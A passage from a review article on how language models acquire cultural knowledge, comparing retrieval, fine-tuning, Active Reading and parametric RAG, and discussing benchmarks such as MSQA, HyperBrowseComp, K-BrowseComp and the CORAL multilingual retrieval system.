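| Analysing | 81.57 | 92.50 | 10.9 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Evaluating | 84.29 | 91.61 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
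| Creating | 82.75 | 85.76 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Retrieval helped most with recall and hardly at all with creating, where the three models scored within half a point of one another. Lee and colleagues suggest that retrieved text may hold back originality, but their test can't show that because no model had to create anything. Every question was multiple choice, and for those at the creating level, experts had decided in advance which option was the most appropriate and innovative.

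The closed-book scores suggest a simpler explanation, because all three models did worse on remembering than on creating, which is supposedly the hardest level. A model can't work out the name of a settlement from general principles, but good sense may be enough to choose the best of four exhibition plans, so a passage about Hakka customs may add little. Some of the remaining errors may also reflect differences in taste between the models and the experts. The results are good evidence that retrieval supplies Hakka facts, but weak evidence about how it affects creative work.

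Even the gain in recall may not come from the documents alone. The open-book prompt allowed up to ten steps of reasoning, while the closed-book prompt asked only for answer letters, and reasoning by itself can improve recall. The paper also describes its set-up inconsistently. One passage names older models and mentions fine-tuning them on Hakka culture before the test, which would change the meaning of "closed-book" if it applied to the models in the table.

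### Why real gains will be smaller

The Latin American and Hakka results are best read as upper bounds on what these systems would gain in ordinary use, because the researchers generated the questions from the same documents that the system then searched. The documents therefore always contained an answer, and it was easier to find because a question written from an article tends to repeat the article's names and phrases. Poulenard and colleagues made the search easier still by including the four answer options in the query and searching only articles on the right topic. A person who asks a chatbot about a dish doesn't provide answer options or limit the search to the right articles, and might not know the dish's name.

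How much this matters depends on how many of the users' questions the collection can answer. If s is that share, then

overall accuracy = s × (accuracy when the answer is there) + (1 − s) × (accuracy when it is not)

If Wikipedia answered only half of the questions that people ask about Latin American culture, and retrieval neither helped nor harmed the rest, Qwen2.5-3B would score about 77% instead of 93%. The true figure could be lower, because irrelevant passages can mislead a model.

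The documents also define what counts as correct. Karmim and colleagues checked 100 of the generated answers and found that the source articles supported every one, but this doesn't show that the articles describe the culture accurately. The articles also cover the culture unevenly, with 1,306 on music and only 140 on crafts. Poulenard and colleagues attribute this to the interests of Wikipedia's editors, not to the importance of crafts in Latin America. Traditions that people pass on by word of mouth or by practising a craft are less likely to appear, and a test built from the collection won't show that they are missing.

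### Training on the same documents

If the documents exist, developers could train the model on them instead of retrieving them. Training a finished model further on a smaller body of text is called fine-tuning. Poulenard and colleagues reject it for cultural facts because, they argue, further training on new text makes models forget what they knew, and retrieval works better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on questions paired with answers. The studies they cite support preferring retrieval to training on plain text, but don't support either of these claims.

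For the claim about supervised fine-tuning they cite *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), but that study trained models on plain text without questions or answers. It tested them on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States that happened after the models' original training. Mistral 7B scored 48.1% closed-book and 87.5% with retrieval. Training it on the Wikipedia text that contained the answers raised its closed-book score to only 50.4%, or to 58.8% when the training text also included ten paraphrases of each passage. A model apparently has to be trained on several wordings of a fact before it can recall it reliably. Training also made the models worse at using retrieved text. Even the Mistral trained on paraphrases scored 83.0% with retrieval, 4.5 points less than the original model.

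Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, reached a similar conclusion with twelve models. Retrieval beat fine-tuning by a large margin on the least popular facts, which are the closest thing to cultural knowledge in this older research.

Poulenard and colleagues cite *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) for the claim about forgetting. The study's January 2026 version measures how well models answer questions about new material, not what they forget. On questions about events in 2024, Mistral-7B scored 27.6% closed-book, 32.0% after training on plain text and 65.4% with retrieval. Supervised fine-tuning produced the highest score, 81.3%.

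The fine-tuned model's advantage combines knowledge of the events with practice at the test, and the study can't separate the two. Yang and colleagues generated the training and test questions from the same passages, using a different language model for each set, so the fine-tuned model had practised on the same events in the same multiple-choice format. It also had an added component trained to pick an option, which the model with retrieval lacked. To train a model like this for a culture, developers would need thousands of questions and answers about that culture.

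### Active Reading

The best case for training comes from Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. They start from the observation that people don't study by rereading a text over and over. Active Reading has two steps:

1. The model reads a document and proposes ways of studying it. For a historical period, it might suggest placing the events on a timeline. Other strategies include paraphrasing, self-testing and linking the facts to related ones.
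2. The model applies each strategy to the document separately and writes new text. The researchers then train the model on everything it has written.

Researchers tested these training methods on 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, without answer options. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, answered 7.4% correctly before training. Training on the source articles alone raised this to 15.9%, training on paraphrases to 25.7%, and training on generated questions and answers to 47.9%. Active Reading raised it to 66.3%, about the same as the 65.9% the untrained model scored with the right article in its prompt.

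However, the untrained 8B model was weak at using supplied text. It had no training in following instructions, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 90.6% when given the right article. Active Reading did worse than supplying the relevant documents on questions about companies' financial reports, where the trained 8B model scored 26.8% and the untrained one scored 44.4% with the documents. The gap was about 19 points even on questions that mainly asked for information from the reports. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval can achieve substantially better results than theirs.

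The method also takes a very large amount of text. To cover roughly 6,000 source articles, about 0.1% of Wikipedia, the model generated about four billion words, or more than half a million per article. When the researchers added up to 16 times as many articles, the model recalled far fewer of the original facts. They solved this by training with larger updates to the weights and mixing in much more ordinary training text. Even so, a version trained on all of Wikipedia scored only 23.5% on SimpleQA, the test from which the 3,449 questions came. This was up from 7.3% before training and better than the 17.1% of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, but far below 66%.

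Training does have some advantages. The model doesn't need to search when it answers, so the system is simpler and faster, and the prompt stays short. Lin and colleagues also expect a model to connect facts more easily when they are all in its weights. This would help with cultural questions, since one about a wedding might depend on facts about religion, food and family that no single passage contains. Their tests on financial reports, some of which required reasoning as well as recall, don't yet show this benefit.

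### Turning documents into temporary weight changes

Parametric RAG tries to combine the two approaches. The system searches for documents in the usual way, but instead of placing them in the prompt, it adds them to the model's weights for the length of one answer. Su, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that models handle text in the prompt differently from knowledge in their weights and use it less reliably, especially when the two disagree. Long prompts are also slow and costly. If θ stands for the model's normal weights and Δθ for the change that represents one document, the model answers with

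θ + Δθ₁ + Δθ₂ + … + Δθₖ

where k is the number of retrieved documents. There are two main ways to produce each Δθ. Developers can train a small add-on for every document in advance, using rewritten versions of the document and questions about it, and store the add-ons until a search calls for them. Or they can train a second network that converts any document into a weight change on the spot.

Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that the scoring in previous studies had made the method's early results look better than they were. Those studies measured how closely the words of an answer matched the reference answer, which penalizes longer answers. When asked what a singer had fractured in an accident, a model that replied "her nose" and added an explanation scored 0.33, while one that gave only those two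 words scored 1.

Tang and colleagues instead checked whether each reply contained the right answer. They wrote 600 questions about news from 2025, which the models could not have learned in training, and supplied the right passages directly. Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.8% with no documents, 20.3% with the documents as weight changes and 69.8% with the documents as text. The weight changes seem to preserve a passage's general subject but lose most of its details. They also tested weight changes produced on the spot with two smaller models and found no significant improvement over no documents.

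Combining text with weight changes worked best, at 77.2%. Part of a gain like this can come from practice at answering questions, so for two other tests Tang and colleagues trained a general add-on, not tied to particular documents, on 400 examples. On one of these tests, the add-on raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B with text from 28.3% to 47.3%, while the model reached 40.0% with text and document-specific changes. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, document-specific changes helped more than practice. An effect this large from practice alone is a good reason for caution about the trained graph encoder and supervised fine-tuning, since neither study controlled for it.

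Storage is another obstacle. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, each document's add-on takes up about 6.7 megabytes. At that rate, add-ons for the 5,848 Latin American articles would take up about 39 gigabytes, compared with 57 megabytes for the text. If someone corrects an article, the developers must also retrain its add-on, whereas with a text collection they only have to replace the article.

### The missing cultural comparison

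These training studies tested knowledge of recent news, science, finance and general Wikipedia facts, not cultural knowledge. The closest cultural evidence comes from Karmim and colleagues, who report that PatagonIA, a model specialized in Chilean Spanish, correctly answered 82.0% of the questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America. The general-purpose GPT-4.1 mini scored about the same (81.5%), and Mistral-medium scored slightly higher (83.9%). This is weak evidence against regional training, because the comparison does not include the same model before it was specialized, and specializing in a variety of Spanish is different from training on the articles the test is based on.

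A direct comparison looks feasible because the Latin American collection is about the same size as the set of articles on which Active Reading worked well. Researchers could train Qwen2.5-3B on the collection and see how close it comes to 93.4%. They would need to score it by country and include some questions that the articles do not answer directly, where training might have an advantage. For now, there is a stronger case for retrieval when cultural facts have been written down, since it has worked in cultural tests and is much easier to correct. Training would also require documents, since Active Reading starts from an article.

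## Whether local evidence exists online and search finds it

The systems in the previous section searched collections in which researchers had already placed the answer. Nobody does this for the open web. There, a search can fail because nobody has written the knowledge down, because the page is somewhere that search engines index badly, or because the model reads the right page and does not recognize the answer. The losses multiply:

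share of questions answered from evidence = w × f × r

Retrieved evidence answers a share w × f × r of the questions, where w is the share of questions whose answers are online, f is the share of those answers that the search returns, and r is the share of returned answers that the model recognizes and uses. If all three are 80%, the evidence answers 51% of the questions, and the rest depend on parametric fallback.

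Most benchmarks, including MSQA and both tests of browsing agents discussed below, cannot measure w because their makers accept a question only if a public source contains the answer.

### Native-language facts with a known source

Native speakers built MSQA by reading encyclopedias, academic papers, government sites, dictionaries, news outlets, forums and folklore sites in their own language. They wrote each question in that language and linked it to at least one source. The questions are in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian and Spanish. They cover history, beliefs, social customs, language, and cultural products and symbols.

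Chen and colleagues also tried the questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao while building the test. Reviewers rechecked questions that the models often got right, and could revise or replace them. The scores therefore probably understate how well models know local facts in general.

In the main test, published in July 2026, 21 models answered every question five times without documents. Chen and colleagues ranked them by a score that combines C, the percentage of all answers that were correct, with A, the percentage correct among the questions a model attempted:

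F = 2 × C × A ÷ (C + A)

Gemini-3.1-Pro did the grading. It was also the top-scoring model, which is awkward, but its grades matched human ones on 98% of 600 checked answers, and it was no more lenient with its own. Six of the 21 models show the range:

| Model | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | F | Highest F by language | Lowest F by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 68.7 | French, 79.7 | Japanese, 52.8 |
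| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 55.6 | French, 66.5 | Chinese, 44.5 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 52.8 | French, 67.8 | Japanese, 35.5 |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 49.0 | French, 68.9 | Chinese, 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.0 | 6.8 | 54.2 | 40.4 | Portuguese, 55.7 | Japanese, 21.8 |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 65.3 | 26.2 | French, 34.7 | Japanese, 10.3 |

The gaps between languages partly reflect differences in question difficulty. The Japanese set has more hard questions about history and belief, while the Thai and Portuguese sets are easier. Claude-Opus-4.7's F score of 11.3 in Chinese may also reflect caution more than missing knowledge, because F penalizes a model for declining to answer. A model that attempted only a tenth of the questions and got 65% of those right would score about 12.

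The ranking depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, each model's net score is its correct answers minus its wrong ones. Claude-Opus-4.7 then scores 17.8, ahead of Claude-Opus-4.6 at 14.0 and GPT-5.5 at 11.9. Gemini-3.1-Pro still leads easily, with 38.3.

Chen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the models' training data. Doubao-2.0-Pro-H, a Chinese model, scored 55.7 in Chinese and 27.6 in Japanese. On the 84 French questions, the French-oriented CroissantLLM answered 11 correctly (13.1%), while Qwen3-1.7B, a general model of the same size, answered 3 correctly (3.6%). This comparison is weak evidence by itself because the counts are small and the models differ in other ways.

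### Confidence and repeated attempts

A model could make up for some of these gaps by searching whenever it was unsure, but the models were rarely unsure. Chen and colleagues asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer, and most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they gave a score above 90.

Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The average gap was 34.1 points for GPT-5.2, 58.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. They call GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, which seems generous for an average gap of about a third of the scale. A system that searched only when the model reported doubt would skip the search for many of the questions that needed one.

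Repeated attempts helped only if the model already had some of the knowledge. Chen and colleagues took up to 32 answers per question and compared the share of questions with at least one right answer to the share with every answer right. The gap was wide, partly because of simple arithmetic. A model that is right half the time on every question will get at least one of eight answers right 99.6% of the time, and all eight right 0.4% of the time. But both scores stayed low where the model's knowledge was weak or absent. More sampling is unlikely to help with those questions, so the model needs a document.

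### What web search added

Every MSQA answer has a known source, so w is close to 1, and with a perfect search, recognition would be the only obstacle. Chen and colleagues gave several models results from one standard web-search pipeline, in the same format, but the gains were small. GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite gained 4–5 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. They left out Gemini-3.1-Pro because they could not connect it to the pipeline.

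They blame both poor indexing of local sources and models' failure to use what the search returned. Both explanations are plausible, but they don't report how often the results contained the answer, so f can't be separated from r. They also allowed parametric fallback by prompting each model to weigh the search results against its own memory and give whichever answer it judged most correct. DeepSeek-V3.2's score could have stayed flat because the results were useless or because the model answered from memory instead.

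A second experiment compared search with simply translating the question into English:

| Condition | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original language, no search | 21.1 | – |
| English translation, no search | 25.5 | 4.4 |
| Original language, with search | 25.9 | 4.8 |
| English translation, with search | 25.8 | 4.7 |

Translation gained almost as much as search although it supplied no evidence, so it can only have helped the model understand the question or recall the answer. The 0.4-point difference would be about four questions out of 1,064, which is too small to matter.

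Translation and search together scored no more than search alone, though they should have scored about 30 if they had helped with different questions. The table fits either of two possible explanations. The first is that both helped with mostly the same questions, perhaps those about facts that are fairly well known abroad, in which case the search results may have partly helped the model recall things it had already learned. The second is that searching in English missed local pages that the original wording would have found.

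These scores also don't match the main results. The starting score of 21.1 is lower than any of the 21 models' scores in the main test, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 18.5%, compared with 39.0% in the main test. Chen and colleagues also report a calibration error of 39.1 points for Gemini-3.1-Pro, but a model that is right 68% of the time can be overconfident by at most 32 points. The smaller experiments may have used harder questions or stricter grading. Comparisons within each experiment are therefore safer than comparisons between them, and a single pipeline is weak evidence about web search in general.

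Chen and colleagues also searched for English sources that could have supplied the answers, and found direct evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions (4.7%). The search could have missed some, and they acknowledge that it does not rule out English text in the models' training data. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) similarly notes that native-language editions of Wikipedia often cover regional topics missing from the English one. Since Gemini-3.1-Pro answered two-thirds of MSQA correctly, it probably learned many of these facts from text in other languages.

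### Asking people what the web leaves out

Researchers who want to find unwritten knowledge have to start with people instead of pages. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Cartography*, had people in Nigeria and Indonesia work with a language model to find what models lack. Their tool, Culture Explorer, builds a branching tree of questions and answers:

1. The tool offers a topic, such as gifts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo suggests up to five questions about it.
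2. The annotator keeps, edits, deletes or replaces them. In one example, a Muslim woman from Java changes a question about Christmas gifts to one about gifts at Eid al-Fitr.
3. The model suggests up to five answers and estimates how likely each is to be correct. The tool highlights any answer at or below 40%, which shows the annotator where the model is weak.
4. The annotator corrects the answers and adds new ones. One is *salam tempel*, a custom in which elders give children small amounts of money, usually as new banknotes in envelopes.
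5. The model uses the edited tree to suggest more specific questions, and the process repeats.

Nineteen Indonesians from 13 ethnic and language groups wrote 586 answers in this way, and nine Nigerians from seven groups wrote 521. They earned bonuses according to how much they changed or added. For comparison, the same people answered a fixed list of questions that they could not edit.

Ziems and colleagues then asked seven models the questions, prompting each for ten more answers at a time until it had given 100. Their measure was

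recall@100 = human answers found among the model's 100 answers ÷ all human answers

GPT-4o's judgments of whether an answer matched agreed with a researcher's on 64 of 75 checks. DeepSeek R1, the best of the seven models, recalled 85% of the Indonesian answers and 82% of the Nigerian ones. It had recalled 91% and 92% on the fixed questions, so letting people choose the questions uncovered more gaps. One gap was *baseprah*, a communal meal in Borneo at which people of different social status eat together.

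Recall@100 is a lenient measure because it counts up to a hundred answers, more than a user would read on a topic like gifts. The weaker models still did badly. Mixtral-8x22B, for example, recalled only 37% of the Indonesian answers.

Web search did not improve GPT-4o's recall. The model recalled 65.9% of the Indonesian answers without search and 61.9% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the Nigerian answers, its recall fell from 69.7% to 54.8%, a statistically significant drop. Ziems and colleagues suggest that search may have drawn the model towards the best-known customs, and they conclude that the data are "Google-Proof".

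That conclusion goes too far. Listing a hundred customs is a different task from looking up one, and search results on a broad topic may well be narrower than the model's memory. The comparison also measures only what the model listed, so it doesn't show whether the missing customs are online or whether a thorough search would find them.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that many of the missing answers had been written down. A researcher took 50 questions on which GPT-4o had missed at least one answer and asked them of the larger GPT-4.5, adding hints that narrowed the question without giving the answer away. For example, when the missing answer was Otu-Odu, an initiation for Igbo women, the hint was to ask about initiation rituals for women in Igbo culture. GPT-4.5 recalled 72% of the missing Indonesian answers and 48% of the Nigerian ones. Unless GPT-4.5 was guessing, it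 had learned these answers from text. For these customs, the breadth of the original question was at least as much of a problem as missing evidence.

Ziems and colleagues recruited all their participants through Upwork, an online freelancing site, from people who could communicate in English. This biases the sample against knowledge held by people who rarely go online, which is also less likely to be on the web.

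### Training on the answers people gave

Once people have supplied the missing knowledge, developers can put it in a collection for retrieval or train a model on it. Ziems and colleagues tried training and report gains of up to 19.2 points. The largest gain was for Llama-3.1-8B on the Indonesian part of CulturalBench, where accuracy rose from 46.2% to 65.4%. There were only 26 questions, so this was a rise from 12 correct answers to 17. Training on the answers to the fixed questions gave the same score.

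The results on BLEnD, which has more than 16,000 questions per country, are much more reliable. Llama improved from 66.5% to 73.6% on Indonesia and from 56.0% to 62.5% on Nigeria. With the answers to the fixed questions, it improved nearly as much on Indonesia, to 73.2%, but less on Nigeria, to 59.3%. Qwen2-7B started higher and changed by about a point or less, getting slightly worse on Indonesia.

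The roughly 500 new answers per country seem unlikely to have contained enough facts to explain Llama's gains. The researchers started from the base version of Llama, which had not been trained to answer questions, so some of the improvement may come from practice at answering them. Retrieving the new answers would have tested their value more directly.

### Agents that search for many steps

A single search may not be enough. A browsing agent is a model that can search, read pages and use what it learns to search again. *BrowseComp-ZH* tested such systems on the Chinese web in April 2025. The best, OpenAI's DeepResearch, answered 42.9% of the questions, while GPT-4o answered 6.2%. The paper attributes the difficulty to Chinese content being scattered across platforms and to the need to combine information from several pages.

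*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder test, with 423 questions in 13 languages, including Javanese, Telugu and Uzbek. Native or highly proficient speakers wrote the questions by starting from an obscure public fact and working backwards to a question that would make it hard to find. They removed 77 of the original 500 questions because models could answer them without the web.

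One German question starts with a video about a truck-driving game. The agent has to find the moment when the presenter complains about a pavement, locate the real street, identify the bank on it, and check the bank's pay report for 2010 to see which division had the second-highest operating profit. The question is a hard test of search in German but has little to do with German culture. Economics and business is the largest subject in the test, and about 64% of the questions need evidence from video, images, scanned pages or other sources that aren't ordinary text.

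The models could take up to 25 steps per question. They used either their provider's own search or an independent service called Exa:

| Model | Provider's search (%) | Exa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31.68 | 22.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.53 | 18.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.15 | 26.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15.84 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.58 | not tested |

All five models failed to answer the same 244 questions (57.68% of the total), even with their providers' search. Every answer is public, and a second person checked each one, so the models can't have failed because the answers were never written down.

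Changing the search tool moved scores by 7 to 9 points in either direction, so the same model can look much better or worse at finding local evidence depending on its search tool. Switching Gemini 3.7 Flash to Exa lowered its score by 5 points on the 41 questions that needed only ordinary web pages, 8 points on those involving video and 14 on those involving PDFs or books. Aji and colleagues suspect that Gemini is closely adapted to Google Search and YouTube. Much local knowledge is spoken in videos or printed in scanned books, so access to such material could matter considerably for cultural questions too.

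The amount of text in a language did not predict the results. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 42% of the Uzbek questions and 13% of the German ones. Each language has its own questions, so the German score is probably lower because the writers made those questions harder.

For the same reason, the scores don't estimate how often search fails in ordinary use. Native speakers who tried 30 of the questions got 15 right and took a median of 55 minutes. Gemini got 13 of the same 30 right. Asking what to bring to a Javanese wedding is a much easier question. In the study by Ziems and colleagues, GPT-4o with search scored 91.3% on the Indonesian part of BLEnD, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, a much newer system, scored 23.1% on the Indonesian part of HyperBrowseComp. BLEnD's answer options account for some of this gap, but most of it probably comes from how the writers chose their questions.

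### Finding the page and missing the answer

*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests Korean search without the difficulty of video and scanned pages, because all its evidence is public text. It contains 300 questions collected by hand. One is about a poem in a mock university entrance exam from June 2018. The agent has to identify the poet, find the tenth collection published in the poet's lifetime, and give the title of its thirteenth poem.

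With up to ten searches, GPT-5.5 answered 45.67% of the Korean questions correctly, GLM-5.1 30.67% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30.00%. On the original BrowseComp, which is mostly in English, the reported scores are 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Those scores came from different set-ups and questions, so the gap doesn't measure a disadvantage on Korean questions.

Models developed in Korea did worse, with a top score of 10.33%. Local training may help a model recall local facts, as the French comparison on MSQA hints, but browsing also requires planning searches and tracking results. One Korean model produced so many malformed search commands that it got no score.

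Lee, Yoon and colleagues read through the agents' steps and found that many errors came after the agent had retrieved relevant evidence. In one question, the agent had to identify a K-pop group, Ladies' Code, from clues about a competition before its debut, a member's nationality and its albums. The agent searched for each clue separately, never checked one group against all of them, and answered Winner, which fails the album condition. In other cases, an agent settled on a plausible candidate early and then searched only for material about it.

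The researchers call such errors the dominant ones once retrieval has succeeded, but they give no counts for the 300 questions, so it is uncertain how much r contributes to the failures. Some of the closed-book errors on MSQA are similar to the K-pop example. In 47.3% of the wrong answers, the model confused a custom, belief or symbol with another, often one better known around the world. A model that makes this mistake could easily pick the familiar name from a page that contains both.

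More searching did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong, presumably because it kept looking on the hard questions. When the researchers raised the limit to 20 searches on a sample of 100 questions, accuracy went from 29% to 28% for Gemma-4-31B-it and from 12% to 16% for K-EXAONE-236B-A23B. Both models are fairly weak on this test, and a stronger one might make better use of the extra searches.

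A good deal of Korean material is easy to find through search, even when the question's author tries to hide it. To generate another 100 hard questions, the researchers had an AI agent write questions from Korean web pages and try to make the answers hard to find. They rejected 168 of the 268 candidates, most of them because the answer turned up directly in search results.

People may not do better than agents on the hard cases. Four native Korean speakers divided a sample of 30 handwritten questions among themselves, spent up to 30 minutes on each, and solved 1, while GPT-5.5 solved 15. Agents have probably improved since these tests, where the newest models were GPT-5.5 for K-BrowseComp and GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash for HyperBrowseComp.

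### Telling the causes apart

The simplest way to isolate r is to give the model the source page and ask again. *Information Asymmetry across Language Varieties* (2026) does this with facts that appear in the Cantonese or Bavarian Wikipedia but not on the corresponding Mandarin or German page. Models consistently failed questions about these facts closed-book and improved substantially when given the opening section of the local article. This suggests that for short facts on a single page, the main problem is getting the page to the model.

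MSQA would allow the same test in 11 language groups, because every question comes with a source link. If GPT-5.2 scored 90% with the source page but gained only 5 points from web search, the problem would be the search. If it still scored 40% even with the source page, a better search engine would make little difference. Researchers could also measure f directly by checking whether the source page appeared in the search results.

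Unwritten knowledge is the hardest cause of failure to establish, because a failed search can't prove that no page exists. A native speaker who knows the local sites can at least show that this is likely. When an answer seems to be missing, more searching only uses more tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol used about 2.2 million per HyperBrowseComp question with Exa. Someone who knows the custom has to write it down before a search can find it.

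When knowledge is poorly indexed, a different search tool, a direct search of local sites, or a curated knowledge base built from those sites helps more than a stronger model. A stronger model helps most when the search results already contain the evidence, particularly if it checks each candidate answer against every condition in the question.

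## Choosing the language and region of the sources

A search can return good pages on the right topic but from the wrong culture. This can easily happen because passages are usually ranked by similarity to the question. An embedding model turns the question and each passage into vectors, or lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. If someone asks in English what families in West Java serve at a wedding, a long English article about wedding food in another country may be closer to the question than a short Sundanese article that names the dish. Chen and colleagues say web search added so little on MSQA partly because it returned evidence that didn't fit the question's cultural frame.

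Putting all languages in one index can make this worse, because there are more passages to choose from for the same few places in the prompt. It also doesn't guarantee sources in several languages. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran searches that could return passages in several relevant languages, but 94% of the passages retrieved for English questions were in English. Across all languages, OpenAI's embedding model was 1.29 times as likely to return a passage in the question's language as one in another language, and M3, an open model, was 1.64 times as likely. But for questions in Nepali and Haitian Creole, most of the retrieved passages were in other languages.

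### Four fixed designs

Most multilingual RAG systems use one of four designs, and apply it to every question:

- **Same-language search** looks only at sources in the language of the question. A Korean question searches Korean text.
- **Pooled search** looks at all languages at once and ranks the passages together. The 2026 WSDM Cup, a search competition, sets this task with English queries and about 10 million documents in Chinese, Persian and Russian.
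- **Query translation** turns the question into English and searches only English sources. It gives access to a large collection but misses anything that nobody has written in English.
- **Document translation** uses pooled search, then translates the retrieved passages into English before the model reads them. This helps a model that reads the original language poorly, but it can't help if the search returned the wrong passages.

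### How CORAL chooses its sources

Lee, Song and Kang (2026), in *CORAL*, let the system choose its sources separately for each question and change them if the results are poor. Their system, from April 2026, searches Wikipedia in 13 languages and works in five steps:

1. **Corpus selection.** A large language model, called the planner, reads the question and picks up to three language editions. It normally includes the language of the question and adds others if the question mentions, for example, a local institution.
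2. **Retrieval.** The system takes the five closest passages from each edition.
3. **Scoring.** The same model, now acting as a critic, gives each passage four whole-number scores from 0 to 5. They measure relevance (s_rel), usefulness (s_use), clarity and specificity (s_spec), and compatibility with the question's language, culture and subject (s_comp).
4. **Sufficiency check.** The critic decides whether the passages it has kept are enough to answer the question.
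5. **Revision.** If they are not, the planner changes the editions, rewrites the query, or does both, and the process repeats.

The critic's scores combine as follows:

s_tot = s_rel + 0.5(s_use + s_spec + s_comp)

The system keeps a passage only if each of the four scores is at least 2 and the total is at least 6. A clear passage about wedding food in the wrong country might score 5 for relevance, 2 for usefulness, 4 for specificity and 1 for compatibility. Its total of 8.5 is high enough, but the system rejects it because its compatibility is below 2. When the loop ends, a smaller model, called the generator, answers the question using the five best passages.

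One Korean question was about *jesa*, a rite in which people bow twice to honour their ancestors. Pooled search returned passages from roughly the right culture, but they didn't give enough evidence to answer the question. Some mentioned *jesa* without describing the ritual, and others were about first-birthday parties, Confucianism and the Chuseok festival. CORAL found a Korean passage that explained the bowing.

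The planner can also infer which culture a question is about when the question's language gives no clue. All the BLEnD questions in this test were in English, but for questions about West Java the planner often chose Sundanese and Indonesian sources. The critic then tended to keep more of the Indonesian passages, because Sundanese Wikipedia covers less.

### What the choice of sources changed

The main test used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, as the generator. It answered 5,081 multiple-choice questions from BLEnD and 1,345 questions about culture from CLIcK, which is in Korean. The low-resource group consists of the questions associated with Amharic, Assamese, Azerbaijani, Hausa and Sundanese, and the high-resource group of those associated with Arabic, Chinese, English and Spanish. All figures except the gap are percentages of correct answers:

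| Design | BLEnD, all | BLEnD, low-resource | BLEnD, high-resource | Gap (points) | CLIcK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 62.13 | 55.65 | 69.29 | 13.64 | 48.10 |
| Same-language search | 63.93 | 56.80 | 71.31 | 14.51 | 53.53 |
| Query translation | – | – | – | – | 56.06 |
| Pooled search | 63.49 | 56.48 | 69.84 | 13.36 | 50.78 |
| Document translation | 64.27 | 57.83 | 69.76 | 11.93 | 53.75 |
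| CORAL, GPT-OSS-120B as planner | 67.14 | 60.47 | 73.51 | 13.04 | 58.66 |
| CORAL, Qwen3-235B as planner | 67.84 | 61.83 | 72.76 | 10.93 | 58.88 |

With the Qwen planner, CORAL gained 5.7 points on BLEnD over no retrieval, while the fixed designs gained 1.4 to 2.1. It beat the best fixed design by 3.6 points on BLEnD overall, 4.0 on the low-resource group and 2.8 on CLIcK. Some gains in the paper's text differ from these. For example, the text gives 3.58 points for low-resource languages, which is almost exactly the lead for all BLEnD languages together.

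The BLEnD questions are in English, so "same-language search" there means searching English Wikipedia. Lee, Song and Kang also tried searching only the Wikipedia edition in the culture's own language, which requires telling the system which culture each question is about. Accuracy on the low-resource group fell to 51.9%, almost 4 points lower than with no retrieval, and accuracy on the high-resource group fell by nearly 2 points. On CLIcK, searching only Korean Wikipedia raised accuracy by more than 5 points.

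Searching in the local language is therefore a poor general rule. It worked for Korean, which has a large Wikipedia, and for exam questions on subjects such as history and law, which encyclopedias cover well. A small Wikipedia is much less likely to include what children in Assam eat as a snack. Even if the search finds the right Assamese passage, a small model may have trouble understanding it.

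How well pooling works depends on the model. On CLIcK, it was the weakest form of retrieval for Llama-3.2-3B, but with Qwen3-8B it reached 70.1%, compared with 62.7% for query translation. Two Ministral models also scored 7 to 8 points higher with pooling than with query translation. Stronger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, so they would lose less from a pooled index and benefit from the Korean sources in it.

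### How much the larger model contributes

Both planners have dozens of times as many parameters as Llama-3.2-3B, so some of CORAL's gain may come from their parametric knowledge. If the planner learned the answer in training, it can add a useful detail to the query, and the critic can favour passages that agree with what it learned. In a sample of 158 rewritten queries, 54% narrowed the search by adding constraints or details. Lee, Song and Kang found that these rewrites often added context the critic had identified as missing, and some of that context could have come from the larger model's parameters.

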